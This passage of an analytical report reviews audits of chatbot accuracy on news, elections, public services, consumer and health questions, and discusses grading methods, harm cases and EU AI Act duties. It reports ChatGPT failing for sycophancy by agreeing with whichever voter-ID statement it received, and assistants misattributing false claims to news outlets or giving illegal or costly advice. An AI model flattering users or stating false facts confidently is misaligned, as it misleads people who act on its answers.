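1. The Radio France item was a satirical segment. Gemini repeated a lewd pun from it without mentioning that it was comedy.
2. The attached link led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph, which contained none of the information in the answer.
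3. Gemini altered a quotation from the segment, changing the tense and adding "no, no".
4. It repeated a claim that the gesture was part of Musk's appeal to white supremacists, and credited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and pointed to a Le Monde article behind a paywall.
5. It didn't give the background or the competing views that a reader would need to judge the question.

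The answer looks well sourced because it names Radio France and Wikipedia and includes a link. A reader would have to follow the link and search for the original segment to find the problem. The journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, which few users would spend.

### What changed after the first round

The BBC had already tested the same four assistants in December 2024. Owen (2025) reports that it gave them access to its website and had its own journalists review the answers. To look for progress, the EBU and BBC compared only the BBC's results from the two rounds:

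| Significant issues in BBC tests | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

If we treat the answers as independent, the overall improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The gain in accuracy is less certain (p ≈ 0.11), and it came from Gemini and Copilot, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

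Differences between the two rounds could also affect the comparison. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which may have hidden some progress. On the other hand, the organisers had to fix the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer of them covered developing stories, which are especially hard for assistants.

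The broadcasters have an interest in the result. They compete with assistants for audiences, and their reputations suffer when an assistant attributes a false claim to them. CBC/Radio-Canada, one of the participants, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The EBU says in its press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it is pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism.

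Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between them, but the journalists still knew they were grading AI. They did not grade human-written articles by the same rules, so the study can't show how much worse the assistants were than ordinary journalism. Journalists at some broadcasters may also have graded more strictly than those at others. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, a wider gap than sampling error would normally produce with about 120 answers each. Differences between languages could also have contributed to this gap.

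Reuters asked the companies for comment. Its story, which Deccan Herald published as *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows*, cites earlier company statements. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce hallucinations, and Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another round. It still cited the 45% figure at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

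### Forum AI's audit

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* presents a larger audit from May 2026. The startup gave four chatbots 3,136 prompts and collected 12,542 answers on subjects including politics, foreign affairs, health care and the economy. The launch post mentions GPT-5.5 but does not specify the versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Automated graders scored each answer for accuracy, neutrality and the quality of its sources. Experts from both American political parties, including former cabinet officials, economists and journalists, first defined what a good answer looks like. Forum AI then adjusted the graders until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

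| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of failures on neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 9% | Left 16 times as often as right |
| Gemini | 25% | Left 5 times as often as right |
| Claude | 41% | Left 13 times as often as right |
| Grok | 43% | Right 4 times as often as left |

Some errors were small, such as a share price that was wrong by a few dollars. Others were more serious. Gemini stated that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Claude had the best average score for sources, yet over 40% of its answers contained a false claim.

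Almost a quarter of all answers failed on neutrality, a category that includes both sycophancy and political bias. In one pair of opposing prompts, Forum AI gave the chatbots the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". Claude and Gemini passed. ChatGPT failed for sycophancy because it agreed with whichever statement it received, and Grok failed for political bias because it took the right-wing position both times.

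About 15% of answers cited media controlled by a foreign state, and the share rose to 35% for questions about foreign policy. Such a source can be legitimate when the question is about that government's position. It is harder to explain why Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has.

The results were worst on elections. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. So at least 54% of election answers failed even though graders found no factual error in them.

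Forum AI sells both expert evaluations of AI systems and original content to fill the gaps it finds, so alarming results could bring it customers. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta. She told Bloomberg that she wanted to hold AI companies accountable because they were "essentially grading their own homework". Anthropic said that it would welcome a chance to review the data and that it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

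### How several criteria produce a high failure rate

The more ways an answer can fail, the more answers will fail. If each of *k* criteria fails a share *f* of answers, and the failures are independent, then

combined failure rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With a failure rate of 20% on each criterion, the combined rate rises quickly:

| Criteria | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
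| 5 | 67% |

If 20% of answers fail each of three criteria and the failures are independent, an answer passes all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so about 49% fail at least one. Failures are often not independent, however. The combined rate would be only 20% if the same answers failed all three criteria, and 60% if no answer failed more than one.

If the problems in the broadcasters' study had occurred independently, their combined rate would have been about 58%. It was 45%, which means that problems tended to occur in the same answers, as they did in Gemini's reply about Musk.

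The formula also helps to interpret Forum AI's 90% figure for election answers. If these answers had failed on neutrality and state-controlled sources only as often as answers in general, then adding the 36% with factual errors would bring the total to at most about 76%, even if no answer had more than one of these problems. Election answers must therefore have failed much more often than average on neutrality or sources, unless Forum AI also counted other source problems.

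Mistakes by the grader add up in the same way. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each of three criteria, it will reject about 14% of flawless answers. Forum AI's 86% agreement with experts doesn't show how many of its graders' mistakes were of this kind.

A combined rate is useful to someone who wants to republish an answer without checking it, since any fault would be a problem. The factual error rate is more useful to someone who mainly wants to know whether the facts are right.

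### Chatbots against search engines

The American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested only whether AI tools repeat foreign propaganda. They started with 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They wrote two English questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

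In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and also graded the summaries that the first three sometimes display above their results.

NPR checked whether each AI answer began with a correct reply, accurately analysed the story or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled".

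*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots debunked foreign propaganda stories about three quarters of the time. All six corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots failed completely in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages (15%).

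NPR failed a results page only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood, so a page could pass with one accurate link that a user might never click. The search engines also included Yandex, a Russian engine that may have returned more Russian propaganda than the others. Since all 300 results concern the same 15 stories, the difference between 7% and 15% is less certain than it would be with 300 independent results.

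The AI summaries debunked most of the stories, but they failed more often than ordinary search results did. Google displayed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and its summaries were usually right. Bing displayed one for fewer than half, and most of its summaries did not debunk the story. Because each search engine summarized a different set of questions, their results are not directly comparable.

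Meta AI gave a muddled answer about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake video imitating the magazine. Meta AI waited until the sixth paragraph of its answer to warn that it could find no official confirmation.

Google objected that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said that it bases its answers on search results and encourages users to check the sources. Bing no longer produces a summary for the questions with failed responses that NPR sent to Microsoft, but that doesn't show how it would handle new ones.

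NewsGuard's business is monitoring falsehoods and rating news sources. NPR, which took part in the EBU study, competes with chatbots for audiences. Both might have gained more from a bad result for chatbots, which makes the fairly good result more credible.

### Why the figures differ

The audits' results depend heavily on how strictly the auditors judge the same answers:

| Audit | Stricter standard | More lenient standard |
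|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 81% had at least a minor issue | 20% had a significant accuracy problem |
| Forum AI, election answers | 90% failed on at least one criterion | nearly 36% had a factual error |
| NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots | about 25% were not a full debunk | 7% failed completely |

Even the figures for factual errors are not directly comparable. Forum AI counted any verifiable error, however small. If the broadcasters had also counted minor inaccuracies, their rate would have been about 48%, even excluding errors in quotations. NPR checked only the central claims, so an answer could pass with a wrong date or a poor citation.

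Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. In February 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini on BBC reports, usually within a day of publication. Four of the six models answered more than 90% of 2,100 multiple-choice questions correctly. In a smaller test in April, the models scored lower when they had to answer in their own words. Models that scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions scored only 19% to 70% when a question contained a subtle false premise.

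Most chatbots handled the false premises in NPR's test much better, probably because corrections were already online. NewsGuard had published or prepared fact-checks of all 15 stories, while Suzgun and colleagues altered small details of real events that no fact-checker was likely to have covered. Research by Morgan Wack and others, which Abu-Fadel summarizes, supports this explanation. Models rejected false stories 93% of the time when a certified fact-checker had addressed them and 76% when none had.

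Tests of AI answers about elections also differ in what they ask. Many of Forum AI's prompts concerned contested political issues, while States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms with common questions about how to vote. It found that the answers were incomplete and inconsistent, although accuracy was improving. For someone who needs to know how to register, these findings are more relevant than whether a chatbot describes voter ID laws neutrally.

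Results in English may not hold in other languages. In NPR's test, ChatGPT warned that the figures for a supposed petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the false claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. The models differed, so language may not be the only reason for the different responses. But Suzgun and colleagues found that all six models they tested were least accurate in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89% to 91% in other languages. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

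The three main audits collected answers at different times, and the assistants had changed in between. NewsGuard's regular tests show that newer systems do not always do better. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of cases in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the rate of false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the overall increase came from answering more questions and the rest from a higher error rate among the answers.

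Most of these audits asked each question once in a given language and setting, so they can't separate bias from instability. In 2026 a team at Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The team's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results on 22 questions. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated figures as current or applied one British nation's rules to the whole country. Chatbots were also clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one where a chatbot abandoned a previously coherent answer.

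## Effects on public services, consumer advice and health care

People who ask a chatbot about a benefit, a refund or a symptom often act on the answer. A benefit claimant, for example, needs the correct sum at this year's rate, with any deadline or condition that could cost her money, and she should get the same sum if she asks again tomorrow. If the answer depends on facts the chatbot doesn't have, it should refer her to someone who can find out. Most audits check only some of these requirements, and very few track what happens to users afterwards.

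### Questions about government services

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde et al., 2026) tested 11 models on questions about British public services. Its dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, contains 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers based on 2,781 pages of the government's website, GOV.UK. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote the questions and answers. It wrote the questions in the style of those on Reddit and other forums, and invented a user for each one, with an age, an income and a home region.

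The researchers put 7,355 questions to most of the models, and 500 to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o3. The models had to answer from memory, without searching the web. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Median score | Standard deviation | Average extra claims | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
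| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

The other six averaged between 0.79 and 0.84. "Extra claims" are the claims in a model's answer beyond the number of facts in the reference answer.

Ten of the 11 models declined to answer less than 1% of the questions. The program that detected refusals also mislabelled about one in 150 valid answers as refusals, so most of these rates are hard to distinguish from zero. The researchers counted an answer that recommended an expert as a normal answer, so these rates may understate how often the models referred people elsewhere. The instructions also asked for a concise, factual response and did not invite answers such as "I don't know".

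The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation that led the work, published several examples of wrong answers that could have been costly. GPT-OSS-20B's answer wrongly limited Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, to guardians of a child who had died. Llama 3.1 8B's answer to a parent wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate, which could have led to needless legal costs. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available to her in Scotland, where it is not offered.

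### What a score of 0.87 means

An average of 0.87 does not mean that 87% of the answers were right. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, split each reference answer into separate facts and each tested answer into separate claims. It then judged whether the reference answer supported each claim. The score combines two measures:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1

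score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Majithia and colleagues chose this formula to penalize repetition and long-windedness. But recall counts supported claims without checking how many different facts they cover. A reference answer about a benefit might contain four facts: who can claim, how much they get, how to apply and the deadline.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
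| States each of the four facts once | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| States one of the facts in four different ways | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Gives three of the facts and a wrong deadline | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Gives all four facts and four other correct details | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |

The answer with the wrong deadline scores higher than the entirely correct one because the short reference answer doesn't include the other details. The second answer would lose points only if the software merged the repeated claims.

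Claude's result suggests that something like this happened. Suppose a reference answer has ten facts and Claude's answer makes 26.6 claims, 16.6 more than the reference. If each fact could support only one claim, the highest score would be 2 × 10 / (10 + 26.6) = 0.55. Reaching 0.87 would require a reference answer with about 57 facts, but the average reference answer is only 499 characters. Uneven answer lengths don't explain the gap either. If three quarters of Claude's answers were perfect and the rest had 66 extra claims each, the average would still be only about 0.81.

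The grader must therefore have credited several claims to the same fact, or accepted claims that the reference answer did not support. Majithia and colleagues had people check 100 outputs from different stages of the process and found only minor differences from the grader's judgments, but don't report an agreement rate.

One of the main conclusions of the Open Data Institute's study is that concise answers are less accurate. After seeing three example answers, six models wrote shorter answers, and five of the six scored lower. But the scoring formula itself may favour length, because a longer answer has more chances to include supported claims. To settle the question, someone would have to check how many different facts each answer covered and how many of its claims were false.

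The reference answers have faults too. One printed in the paper tells an employer that a refund usually takes up to three weeks but can take "up to 10 days" with bank details. The reference answers also don't change when GOV.UK does, so a model that correctly gives a new benefit rate could lose points. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset began to go out of date almost as soon as they released it, and they plan regular updates.

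### Uneven answers and changing answers

Majithia and colleagues argue that the large spread in scores makes the models unreliable, but that spread is across different questions. Each model answered each question only once per prompt style, at temperature zero, so the experiment cannot measure outcome consistency, which requires repeated runs.

The figures show that some answers scored very badly. GPT-5.2's average of 0.81, median of 0.96 and standard deviation of 0.33 are roughly what we would see if one answer in seven scored near zero and the rest scored very well. A user can't tell from the average which kind of answer she got. The paper doesn't explain whether the low scores came from false advice or faults in the grading.

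Full Fact's daily tests, described earlier, repeated the same questions over time, which can reveal changes that CitizenQuery-UK misses. The charity's fact-checkers graded the answers by hand, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and compared them with answers they had written themselves. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists the five criteria: factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

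The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and a single test would often miss their occasional inconsistencies. If a chatbot has a 5% chance of giving a wrong answer each day, one test has a 95% chance of missing the fault, while 70 daily tests have a 97% chance of catching it. Asking several times on the same day would also help distinguish random variation from an overnight update.

Outdated answers about voting rules can do serious harm. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined 151,872 answers that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features gave to common questions about the American midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a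 voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, as were a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

### Consumer advice

In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included giving suitable warnings. They reviewed 228 answers instead of 240 because Google displayed an AI Overview, its summary above the search results, for only 28 of the questions.

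| Tool | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% |
| Gemini | 69% |
| Copilot | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 64% |
| Meta AI | 55% |

These scores measure quality, not the share of correct answers. With only 40 questions per tool, the differences among the top four are too small to support a ranking.

The researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although people can put only £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. When asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed the free government service alongside companies that charge high fees. Copilot wrongly stated that passengers are always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight.

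Other answers left out a crucial condition. Some British broadband companies have signed a voluntary code that lets customers leave without a penalty if their connection is too slow. Google AI Overviews and Meta AI told users that they could do this with any provider. A customer who believed this might cancel and then receive a bill.

OpenAI recommended using ChatGPT's search tool for consumer research and said its latest model, GPT-5, was its most accurate. Google and Microsoft said they encourage people to check answers. Which? runs its own money and legal helplines, so it has some interest in showing that expert advice is still necessary. But anyone can check mistakes such as the one about the ISA limit.

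### Health advice

Half of the answers that chatbots gave in a study of health misinformation were "problematic", meaning that they could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm. In February 2025, researchers asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a summary from the publisher, BMJ Group, describes the study, which appeared in BMJ Open in April 2026.

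The researchers rated 30% of the 250 answers as somewhat problematic and 20% as highly problematic. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did much better on questions with a limited set of possible answers. They refused to answer only twice, and their references were on average only 40% complete.

The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation and acknowledge that this may have inflated the 50% rate, so it does not estimate how often ordinary users receive dangerous advice. The test was 14 months old when the study was published. The summary's figure of 29 highly problematic answers from Grok looks doubtful. It would leave only about 21 for the other four chatbots together, yet according to the summary, quality did not differ significantly between the five.

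A missing warning can be as dangerous as a false statement. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes a study of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama in which some answers omitted emergency precautions about miscarriage. Another suggested that a user's heartburn was probably harmless without considering their medical history. An audit that checked only whether each sentence was true could miss these omissions.

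OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, so even a low rate of serious errors could affect many people. But the harm also depends on what they would have done otherwise. A chatbot that is usually right may help someone who has no access to a doctor but harm someone who would have seen one. None of these audits compared using a chatbot with what people would have done without it.

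### Curated sources or the open web

An organisation can limit its chatbot to documents that experts have checked to improve its answers. The chatbot will then use better sources, but it won't be able to answer questions that those documents don't cover. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on reopening talks to join the European Union.

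In one test, a public information service that ran on Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using about 670 expert articles and once by searching the web. Five students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers, some more than once.

| Result | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, among those that answered it | 89% | 85% |
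| At least one source flagged by a reviewer | 6% | 35% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The last row compares different faults, because reviewers could flag curated articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Still, 35% of the web answers relied on at least one source that a reviewer rejected. Few answers had two reviewers, so we don't know how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

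The curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013, which explains much of the gap in coverage. When the articles didn't cover a subject, the model usually declined to answer. It declined far more often than the models in CitizenQuery-UK, which suggests that instructions and sources strongly affect whether a model declines when it lacks information.

Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough idea of what users would get from 100 questions:

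| Outcome | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 43 | 78 |
| Answer with a factual fault | 5 | 14 |
| No proper answer | 52 | 8 |

Web search therefore produces about 35 more accurate answers and eight or nine more faulty ones. It is the better choice if one faulty answer does less harm than about four accurate answers do good. That may be true for questions about how the European Parliament works, but not for questions about a drug dose. A service could also search the web for general questions and refer people to an expert when an error would be dangerous.

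In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, giving the model a list of preferred websites helped only a little, raising those sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. The setup of the software also mattered. The service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, in its 287 web answers, but a nearly identical version that returned citations in a different format cited it 50 times. The runs took place a few days apart, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

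### From a wrong answer to harm

A wrong answer causes harm only if someone relies on it and nobody corrects the mistake in time. The number of people harmed is roughly

people who ask × share of harmful answers × share who act on them × share whom nobody corrects

Suppose 100,000 voters each ask one question and 5.9% get an answer that could mislead them, as in the American study. If half of these 5,900 people would act on the answer, but other sources correct 80% of that half in time, 590 people are harmed. If only a tenth would act on it and other sources correct 95% of them, the number falls to about 30. Audits usually measure only the share of harmful answers, so they can't distinguish between these two outcomes.

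In a survey of 4,189 British adults, Which? found that about half use AI to search for information, and that 47% of those users trust the results to a great or reasonable extent. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. But people who say they trust AI results may not act on them, and may check more carefully when a large sum is at stake.

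The clearest case of measured harm is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow applications after travel and refused the refund. A British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

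Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The chatbot had linked to another page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It is evidence about liability for automated advice, but it can't show how often language models make errors because it doesn't establish what kind of software the chatbot used.

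New York City's chatbot for businesses is a case of plausible harm. The city launched it in October 2023, and in March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that it was giving illegal advice. For example, it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Einarsson and colleagues cite it as an example of confidently wrong advice from a public body. The Markup's tests showed that the advice was wrong but did not measure how many businesses followed it. The city kept the chatbot online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced he planned to shut it down.

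Staff also have to spend time checking answers that turn out to be right, because they can't know in advance which ones are. Einarsson and colleagues paid their reviewers about €10.45 per answer. At that rate, reviewing one answer to each of the 15,000 questions that GOV.UK Chat received by mid-May 2026 would cost about €157,000. Checking a random sample is much cheaper and shows how often the service fails, but it doesn't protect the people whose answers nobody checks.

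| Consequence | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost refund | Air Canada passenger | Measured: C$650.88 in damages |
| Cost of checking | Icelandic information service | Measured: about €10.45 per answer |
| Missed benefit | Wrong rules for Guardian's Allowance | Plausible: a wrong answer in a test |
| Lost vote | Registration deadline that was too late | Plausible: a wrong answer in a test |
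| Unsuitable treatment | Misleading answers about cancer or stem cells | Plausible: experts judged the answers |

The lack of measured cases does not show that harm is rare. A carer who wrongly believes she can't claim an allowance has no reason to complain, and the benefits office has no record of a claim she never made. Similarly, Gemma's summaries of care records left out more of women's health problems than men's, but nobody measured whether the women received less care. An organisation could find some of these cases by contacting a sample of users later and asking what they did.

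### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main accuracy and monitoring requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, systems that triage emergency patients, and many medical devices. A chatbot that only explains the rules for a benefit would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assesses whether a particular claimant qualifies probably would.

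The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and state that level in the instructions for use. The systems must also perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The Act sets no minimum percentage, so the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on technical standards. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become data for later versions.

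After release, the developer must collect and analyse data on how the system performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and tell the developer about risks they find.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, still applies from 2 August 2026. It also covers ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't require their answers to be accurate.
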